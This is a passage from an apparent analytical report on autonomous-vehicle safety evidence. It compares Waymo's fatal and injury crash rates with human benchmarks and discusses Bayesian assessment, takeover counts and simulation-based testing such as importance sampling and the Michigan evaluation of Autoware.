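The best available count comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers human driving in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas during the years when Waymo operated driverless cars in each, between 2021 and 2024. People drove about 222 billion miles there on roads other than freeways, and 4,895 of their vehicles were involved in fatal crashes. That is about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, twice the RAND benchmark. The rate is higher partly because the IIHS study counts vehicles, so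 a two-car crash that kills one person adds two to the total. Counting vehicles is the right way to judge a single fleet, because a fatal crash involving one of its cars would count whichever car the victim was in.

At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 6 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA include at least two deaths before the end of June 2026. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and certain damage or injury resulted.

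The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*, an empty Waymo was stopped in a queue when an SUV approaching from behind at extreme speed hit the car behind the Waymo, pushing that car into it. A person in one of the vehicles died. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* describes an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner and fell into the road. Another car then struck the rider and drove off.

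A third death followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This calculation excludes it because it happened after June and in a city that Waymo's mileage total does not cover. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three deaths.

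If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, about 6 fatal crashes would be expected, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the federal file contained a third fatal crash from the same period and cities, the chance would be about 15 per cent. In the three-number model, the demonstrated bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, slightly above the accepted rate of 2.2. The best estimate of Waymo's rate is about 0.7, a third of the human one, but the true rate could still be as high as a human driver's. Waymo also says that it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Injuries and airbag deployments are more common, so the same miles give much firmer results for them.

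If Waymo had no more fatal crashes, it would reach the threshold soon. With two fatal crashes, it would need 286 million miles. With three, counting the Dallas crash and the miles driven there, it would need about 352 million, which it could pass around the beginning of 2027 at its average pace over the previous eighteen months. But a company that rechecks its record every few months and announces success the first time the figure falls below 5 per cent has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. It should fix the distance and the permitted number of deaths in advance.

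### How firm is the expected number?

The 6 expected crashes are the least reliable part of this calculation. More than four fifths of Waymo's miles came after 2024, the last year of the IIHS data. About 8.6 million of Waymo's miles were in Atlanta, which the study does not cover. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but only 12 per cent of the human miles. The study also uses whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland, while Waymo stayed roughly within the city.

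Several of the differences probably bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought serious enough to report to the police were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. The human figures also include motorcycles, whose death rate per mile Kalra and Paddock put at about twenty times the overall rate. Waymo may, however, do more of its driving at night, when the roads are more dangerous, since 41 per cent of its crashes were in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones.

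Modest errors in the benchmark would change the conclusion. If a properly matched group of human drivers would have had 4.5 fatal crashes, the chance of two or fewer would be 17 per cent. If the figure were 8, the chance would be 1.4 per cent, which most statisticians would accept as good evidence that Waymo is safer. At this stage, a better human benchmark might help as much as another hundred million miles of driving.

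Waymo seems blameless in both the San Francisco and Tempe crashes, but plenty of the human drivers in the IIHS count were blameless too. If we left out the two Waymo crashes for that reason, a fair comparison would have to leave out those drivers as well. If half of the human drivers were blameless, the expected number would be 3 and the observed number zero. The chance of that is 5 per cent, almost the same as before. Counting only the crashes that a driver caused would make the test more relevant, but someone would have to judge fault by the same rules for both groups.

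A record with no deaths can be weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have an average of about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and about a third of the time they would have none.

### The older argument that testing can never be enough

Doubts about proving safety by testing are older than self-driving cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered software for flying aircraft, for which the usual target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of 3, demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. One proposed solution was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a vote among their outputs. If the versions failed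 independently, multiplying their small failure rates together would give a tiny combined rate. Butler and Finelli objected that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and that measuring how often they fail together would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if you know only that a system has run for some time without failing, you should give it about even odds of running for the same time again. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies this work to self-driving cars. It uses the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements so strict that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence that a system meets them.

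Whether a car needs ultra-high reliability depends on the accepted death rate. At 30 miles per hour, the human death rate in RAND's benchmark is about one per 3 million hours, or about 300 times the rate set by the aircraft target. Thousands of cars running the same software can cover the distance needed to demonstrate that human rate in a few years, so the impossibility argument fails for a large fleet already on the road, though it still holds for a small company before launch. It would also hold for one fatal event in 10 billion miles, a target that Zhao and colleagues think self-driving cars might eventually have, because demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event.

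### Starting with some confidence

None of these calculations uses what an assessor knows about the car before the road test. In practice, an assessor will have seen the design, the results of earlier tests and the company's procedures. Bayesian inference is a way to use this knowledge. The assessor states a *prior*, meaning how probable different crash rates seem before the road test, and then updates it with the road test results.

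A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and nobody has good grounds for that much precision. The assessor has to make up some of those probabilities, and they can determine the answer when the record contains few deaths or none.

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for much less. The assessor gives only the probability, θ, that the car meets a design goal, a crash rate of ε or better. They also set a floor, a rate so low that no real car could beat it. Many priors would fit the assessor's θ. The method, called *conservative Bayesian inference*, uses the one least favourable to the car.

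After a test with no deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. Either the car only just meets the goal, with a rate of exactly ε, or it is only just too dangerous, with a rate at the accepted limit, p. The second is the hardest kind of bad car to catch, because its record will look most like a good one's. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is safe enough is at least:

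θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is simpler to work with as odds. A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, and n miles without a death multiply the assessor's starting odds by e^((p − ε)n). So the distance needed is:

n = ln(19 / starting odds) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take RAND's human death rate as p and set the design goal at a hundredth of it, about one death in 10 billion miles. An assessor with 50 per cent prior confidence starts at even odds and needs ln(19) divided by the difference between the two rates, which is 273 million miles. This is almost the same as RAND's answer, although the two methods define confidence differently. Prior confidence of 90 per cent gives starting odds of 9 to 1 and cuts the distance to 69 million miles. With 10 per cent, the assessor needs 476 million miles, much more than RAND's method requires.

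An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure instead of 50 per cent sure therefore needs about 204 million fewer miles without a death. One who starts at 95 per cent would already be convinced and need no road test. The formula can't supply that initial confidence, but to use it the assessor must state how much of the final figure came from the road and how much from elsewhere.

With 90 per cent prior confidence, lowering the design goal from a hundred times safer than human drivers to five times safer raises the required distance only from 69 million to 86 million miles. This makes the approach more usable, since it must be far easier to argue that a car probably meets the lower goal.

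Deaths, however, greatly increase the number of miles required. With the original goal and 90 per cent prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, and two raise it to about 3 billion. This happens because Zhao and colleagues set a floor on the crash rate of one death in a million billion miles. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior puts the good cars at that floor. A death is almost inconceivable at that rate, so even one is strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

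That is too harsh if the count includes crashes like the one in San Francisco. Other drivers will sometimes run into stationary robotaxis however good the software is, so probably no car in ordinary traffic could meet a goal of one fatal crash in 10 billion miles regardless of fault. At that rate, Waymo would have had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of two or more fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. To use the method sensibly, an assessor would have to count only deaths that the driving system caused and compare them with deaths that human drivers caused.

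### What could justify the prior for learned software

An assessor could get prior confidence in conventional software from its verified design, but nobody can yet verify a large neural network this way. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about a separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. It could be simple, contain no learned components and be verified by the usual methods.

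This would help with some failures. A device that brakes whenever the lidar detects something solid within stopping distance does not need to identify the object. But it can't predict that a child on the pavement is about to run out, or recognise that a flashing school bus means stop. Those tasks require the same kind of learned perception as the system being checked, so both may miss the same child. Waymo's checking layer is AI-based, so an assessor could not verify it as a simple conventional device.

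Zhao and colleagues also suggest using history to estimate what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as intended. But there are hardly any such systems. Teoh and colleagues mention two programmes, Uber's and Cruise's, that ended after notorious crashes with pedestrians, and a handful of companies is too few to support a figure like 90 per cent. The approach is also circular, because to know that an earlier system met a goal of one death in 10 billion miles, somebody would have had to observe it for about 30 billion miles.

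Simulated driving could also raise the prior, to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. A strong injury record could too, at least for the more modest goal of being five times safer, because cars that rarely injure people probably rarely kill them. However, the few deaths might come from a rare kind of failure that does not show up in the injury figures. An assessor who relies on the injury record must also avoid counting the same miles twice, once in setting the prior and again in the road test.

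None of this yields a precise number, and two honest assessors could settle on 50 and 90 per cent for the same car. A company has an incentive to argue for the higher figure. Zhao and colleagues note that deciding a car is fit for testing on public roads already requires a good deal of prior confidence. A regulator can ask the company to record its prior confidence, and the reasons for it, before the test begins, when nobody knows the results.

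## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Even for injuries, the right human rate to compare with Waymo's is hard to find, because robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under very different rules.

### Making the comparison fair

Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact involving a driverless car. Teoh and colleagues found one report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure somebody or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

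Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both kinds of record are likely to include: any injury, an airbag deployment, or an injury that the police class as serious or fatal. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi company's figures cover only its own cars and the human rate must be per vehicle to match. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

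Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided Waymo's 127 million miles at the time by its two fatal crashes and got a worse death rate than the American average. This method counts each death entirely against Waymo's miles, although other vehicles were in the same crashes. The result is also unstable, because the same two deaths over 271.3 million miles give a better rate than the average.

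Waymo next adjusts the human benchmark for place. It takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. If a fifth of its miles in a city are in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a fifth of the weight. The weighting usually raises the benchmark, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

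Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 per cent of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may slightly understate its advantage.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

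Over its 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Waymo also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

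The count of 3 serious crashes may be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that classifies it that way, and some reports are not available in time. Teoh and colleagues list two driverless crashes before 2025 that Waymo had reported to NHTSA as serious. The two later fatal crashes bring the total to four, though the police may have graded one of the injuries as less severe. Even 10 such crashes would be 83 per cent fewer than the benchmark, so the uncertainty matters little to the comparison.

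The benchmark matters more. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ widely between the cities. The table compares Waymo's benchmark with the human rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for the IIHS, in injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | Human rate in the IIHS study |
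|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 4.38 | not covered |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the last two columns are nearly equal. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is 3.6 times the IIHS rate. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's covers the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is reasonable for a fleet that stays in the city, but San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the headline figure depends heavily on that benchmark.

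A harsher test uses the IIHS human crash rates for the four cities that have them, with no correction for unreported crashes. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over the miles Waymo drove there. Waymo had about 175, or 53 per cent fewer. This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, since it counts nearly all of Waymo's injury crashes but only the police-reported ones for human drivers. It is useful as a lower estimate of the reduction because Waymo had no part in choosing the human rates.

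The largest part of Waymo's advantage comes from crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. It had 2 single-vehicle crashes against an expected 72, a reduction of 97 per cent. The two smallest reductions were 48 per cent for rear-end crashes (88 against 169) and 59 per cent for secondary crashes (23 against 55), in which the car gets caught up in a collision that began between others. One would expect this pattern from a careful driver surrounded by ordinary ones, because a driver can do much more to avoid hitting someone at a junction than to avoid being hit from behind.

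Koopman worries that a good average might hide a transfer of risk to pedestrians. In the same breakdown, Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, where 93 were expected, and 9 involving cyclists, where 65 were expected. On these figures, both groups are at much lower risk.

### An independent count

The comparison so far comes from Waymo's own staff, although they published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. The IIHS study of July 2026 is the best independent check.

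Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi count instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human count. They began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the incidents happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, three researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the robotaxi had been an ordinary car. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

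They judged that 159 of the crashes were, or might have been, worth reporting. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

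The result depends on the authors' judgement about which crashes to leave out. Before any were left out, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which would have made them look over 80 per cent worse than human drivers. One way to check that judgement is to see whether the crash reports mention the police. They do for 16 per cent of the crashes judged not reportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 68 per cent of those judged reportable. If these shares for all companies also apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them.

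*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides another check, using a language model and a written set of rules to classify the same kind of report. The model classified about a quarter more crashes as reportable than the IIHS study did, which would raise Waymo's count from 64 to about 79. With either count, Waymo's rate would be around 60 per cent below the human rate.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo had 25 crashes in San Francisco, while human drivers at the regional rate would have had about 38. Because the regional rate includes quieter places than the city, the 35 per cent figure probably understates Waymo's advantage.

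In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but this rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been a small fraction of the human one or more than three times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with injury crashes 84 per cent below its benchmark.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

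Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. They also partly reflect fault, because a liability claim normally succeeds only against a driver who bears some responsibility. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study with Waymo of claims over 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, the study found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims.

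A follow-up study covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Against human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. This largely answers the objection that a robotaxi looks safe only because it is a new car with modern safety equipment. The studies are not independent of Waymo, and claims can take a long time to emerge, but claims data are unlikely to have the same errors as police data.

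Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. The share of driverless cars' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

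The mix of crash types doesn't show how many crashes there are, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. But Jang's findings fit Waymo's crash rates, which fell the most for junction and single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also found a weakness in the crash narratives, which companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, working from the narrative alone, identified this in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. The IIHS study also relied on narratives, so its finding that Waymo was rarely the striking vehicle is less reliable than its count of crashes.

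### Slow streets and empty cars

Henry Liu, who directs a centre for transport technology at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with human drivers isn't fair because Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both Waymo and the IIHS left freeways out of the human figures as well, so neither compares Waymo's driving on streets with human driving on freeways. But neither has measured how safe the cars are on freeways, where 22 per cent of the human drivers' reported crashes in the IIHS study areas took place.

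Even on ordinary streets, neither comparison fully adjusts for differences in speed limits or time of day, which also make the comparison of deaths less reliable. Waymo says it cannot adjust for time of day because its human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about winter driving.

Another objection is that robotaxis carry fewer people who could be hurt. Koopman estimates that for this reason alone, they should do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. If a robotaxi has one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty, it carries 0.5 people on average, while a taxi with the same passengers carries 1.5 because it also has a driver.

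Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction is 82 per cent in both the airbag and injury comparisons, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for it.

Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Among the more severe driverless crashes in Jang's data, somebody was hurt in 14 per cent of those with an empty car and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. The figure for human-driven cars was 66 per cent. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. If every Waymo crash had the injury risk of an occupied car, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to roughly 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72 per cent below its benchmark.

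Empty miles also add crash risk without transporting anyone. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, according to an estimate Koopman gave Zipper. If that holds elsewhere, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles driven with passengers. That is still well below 3.77, but a city that cares about total injuries should count all the extra driving that robotaxis bring. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20 per cent safer but increase total driving by 30 per cent would raise the number of crashes by 4 per cent. With Waymo's 82 per cent reduction, total miles would have to grow to more than five times their current level to cancel the benefit.

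### Changing software and dangerous drivers

Waymo's 271.3 million miles span many versions of its software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could suddenly make a safe car dangerous. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them by version would weaken the statistics.

That answer is less persuasive for injuries than it used to be. Waymo averaged about 12 million miles a month over the eighteen months to June 2026, and was driving more than that by the end. Over 12 million miles, human drivers would have about 46 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo would have 8 at its usual rate. A month is therefore enough to tell whether a version is safer than human drivers on injuries. Showing that a version is safer on serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without one, or around five weeks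 at that average pace. Deaths are the only outcome for which resetting the count would leave almost no useful evidence. Publishing the injury figures for each major release would answer most of the objection, although the evidence would arrive only after the release was on the road.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating it does not make a car "safe", and Waymo says that nobody has the mileage figures needed to work out a separate rate for sober drivers. This matters much more for a car that is slightly better than average than for one with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. If dangerous drivers covered 5 per cent of the miles, they would have to account for about 83 per cent of all injury crashes for everyone else to be as safe as Waymo's cars. If they accounted for 40 per cent, as in the invented example used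 earlier, Waymo would still have about 72 per cent fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers.

### One company's record

These rates cover only Waymo, and recalculating them cannot remove that limitation. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues found 10 crashes worth reporting for Zoox and 50 for Cruise, but could not calculate a rate for either without the miles.

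California's regulators collected some mileage data from Cruise before it closed, and the results show that one company's crash record can be a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco, counting crashes of every severity. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after full deployment. The samples are small, with 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, but a fourfold difference is too large to put down to chance.

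Waymo also supplies its own mileage figures. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that outsiders lack the raw data. The IIHS study, published six months later, answers part of that complaint because its researchers have no stake in Waymo and decided for themselves which crashes to count, but they still had to use Waymo's mileage to calculate crash rates. They recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles. This would add little work for companies because they already track where their cars go.

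### Why human takeovers are a poor measure

Before a company has logged driverless miles, the easiest number to find is often its count of *disengagements*, the times during testing when control passes from the system to the human safety driver. California has required companies to report disengagements, and the press and some researchers have used the counts to rank companies. When a company's count falls, its system appears to be getting safer.

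Zhao and colleagues explain why the number of takeovers may not be a reliable measure of safety. The count includes some unnecessary takeovers, made because the driver is nervous about a situation that the car would have handled or because the ride is uncomfortable. It also misses cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't, because the car did something dangerous that neither the software nor the driver noticed, and only luck prevented a crash.

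Suppose that one company's safety drivers take over 50 times in a million miles and prevent 2 crashes, while another's take over 10 times in the same distance and prevent 8. Without those drivers, the second company's cars would have had four times as many crashes as the first's, even though its takeover rate makes it look five times better.

The number of takeovers also depends on how closely the driver is paying attention. People who watch a car drive well for weeks start to trust it and pay less attention, so they intervene less often, even when they should. Takeovers could therefore fall faster than danger does. And if regulators or investors judge a company by its takeovers, the company has a reason to tell its drivers to intervene less or to test on easier roads.

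Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and found that the models predicted future counts well enough to help plan road tests. But they advise against using such a trend to decide whether a car is safe. Takeovers can fall over many releases even if the latest release, the one that matters, is worse than the one before it. The records would be more useful if engineers worked out what would have happened without each takeover.

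### How far the injury record reaches

Waymo had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the upper bound on its rate is 0.76 per million miles at 95 per cent confidence. That is far below Waymo's own benchmark of 3.77 and below the lowest human rate in the table, 1.27. For serious injuries, 3 crashes give an upper bound of about 0.03, against a human rate of 0.21. For deaths, the upper bound calculated earlier is still slightly above the human rate.

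If self-driving cars need only match the average human driver's crash rate, Waymo has therefore met that standard for injuries on ordinary streets in five American urban areas, with its current remote staff. By that standard, neither technical capability nor proof of safety is holding it back in those areas. A regulator could still object to particular behaviour, such as Waymo's failures around school buses, which hardly affects the crash rate.

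The bound is much less useful to a regulator in Oslo, or to one considering a different company's cars. It could be calculated only after officials in Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia had let Waymo's cars onto the road without it, so a company with no driverless miles needs other evidence.

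## Testing rare situations in simulation and on test tracks

A company with no driverless record can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles of driving. The company can test that situation dozens of times a day on a track with a dummy child, or thousands of times a day in a simulator. Developers hope this will spare them the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed to measure a death rate.

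### From the operating domain to a crash rate

Engineers first describe the operating domain, then use it to derive *scenarios*, which are types of situation such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each scenario has many versions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in with two numbers, the distance to the other car when it starts to move across and the difference in speed.

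The gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds determine how hard the car behind must brake. If the other car is 10 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the car behind must slow by at least 5² / (2 × 10), or 1.25 metres per second every second, which is gentle. At 2 metres it must slow by 6.25, close to the limit of about 7 on a dry road. At 1.5 metres it would have to slow by 8.3, which is more than the road allows, so braking cannot prevent the crash.

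The engineers next use recorded traffic to estimate how often each version happens per mile, and run the car's software through the versions to see how often it crashes. They multiply each version's frequency by its crash probability, then add up the results to estimate the true crash rate.

Separate results for each situation can reveal more than a plain crash record. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure rate for a learned component can hide its weak spots. Suppose a camera system misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in heavy rain. If 5 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, it misses about 2 per cent overall. In a wetter city, where 25 per cent of encounters happen in heavy rain, it misses nearly 6 per cent. A regulator there could calculate that figure from the separate rates, but not from the overall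 one.

Testing is difficult because there are so many possible situations. Three conditions with two values each (rain or none, strong wind or light, day or night) make eight situations, and twenty such conditions make over a million. Nobody has measured how often each of them occurs, so engineers either pick representative ones or let simulated traffic produce them.

### Making danger common, then weighting it back

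Simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic is mostly uneventful, so even a fast computer wastes nearly all of its time. *Importance sampling* gets round this. The tester makes dangerous events far more common than they really are, then counts each resulting crash for correspondingly less:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated miles, and Cᵢ is 1 if mile i contained a crash and 0 if it didn't. The traffic in that mile has probability p(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the simulation. The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the crash's weight.

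Suppose other drivers make a dangerous cut-in once in 100,000 miles, and the tester makes it happen once in 100 miles, 1,000 times as often. In 100,000 simulated miles, the car meets about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and crashes in, say, 20 of them. Each of these crashes gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the 20 crashes count as 0.02 crashes in 100,000 miles, or 0.2 per million. At the natural frequency, the car would have to drive about 100 million simulated miles to have the same 20 crashes. Crashes in miles without a cut-in get a weight of about 1.01, because those miles are only slightly rarer in the simulation than on real roads.

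A wrong frequency makes the estimated crash rate wrong. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen once in 20,000 miles, the correct weight is 1/200 and the car has 1 such crash per million miles, five times the estimate. Running the simulation for longer narrows the statistical margin but doesn't correct this error.

A missing scenario is just as harmful. Suppose a ladder falls off a truck ahead once in a million miles, and the car crashes half the time. If its other crashes total 0.2 per million miles, the real rate is 0.7, but a simulation without ladders still gives 0.2. A regulator that accepts a rate of up to 0.5 would approve a car that is too dangerous, and the simulation's output would not reveal the missing scenario.

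### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In full traffic, the tester also has to decide which of many cars should drive dangerously, when, and how. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make these decisions in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). The simulated cars drive like recorded human drivers, except that at selected moments the network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move. Ordinary trial-and-error training made no progress in a related experiment because few moments of driving affect whether a crash happens. The researchers discarded the uneventful moments, over 99 per cent of the data, and trained on the rest.

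In their basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs in realistic traffic and about 3 times in 1,000 runs in the trained traffic, so the average crash in the trained traffic had a weight of roughly 1/20,000. After weighting, the two estimates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. Measuring the crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 runs in the trained traffic and 190 million in the realistic traffic. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision in 156 runs on one and 117 on the other.

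Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result from realistic *simulated* traffic. Their proof requires that the trained traffic can produce every crash that the realistic simulation can. If ladders are missing from both, the estimate is too low even though the proof holds.

In practice, the method can also produce too low a crash rate, as happened with one variant of the training. The researchers could detect the error because they had 234 million runs in realistic traffic for comparison. Repeating that check for every software release would take a lot of computing.

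### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

Henry Liu, who questioned the comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, leads the University of Michigan group behind this work. In October 2026 the group published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assesses Autoware, an open-source automated driving system that many researchers use. The group tested Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The tests covered urban streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, in daylight and dry weather.

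The first part of the assessment resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills with 783 test cases, each run three times, and the car fails a skill if it has a single collision. For the cases where another vehicle cuts in, the team took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic, graded the possible versions by how much braking they required, and chose 36 that were neither trivial nor impossible.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It could handle cut-ins, follow another car, cope with a car drifting over from the next lane, stop for pedestrians at a crossing, get past a badly stopped vehicle and obey a traffic light. It hit pedestrians who stepped into the road away from a crossing in 79 per cent of runs, and oncoming cars that drifted into its lane in 71 per cent. It also failed the unprotected left turn, although it crashed in fewer than 3 per cent of those runs. Autoware sometimes drove poorly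 even in tests it passed, overreacting to 81 per cent of cut-ins.

Liu and colleagues attach 95 per cent confidence to a pass, but this depends on assuming that a car that handles one version of a situation will also handle similar ones. For cut-ins, they assume zero probability of a hidden failure near a passed case. This is a strong assumption for a learned component, which can fail on an input very similar to one it has just handled.

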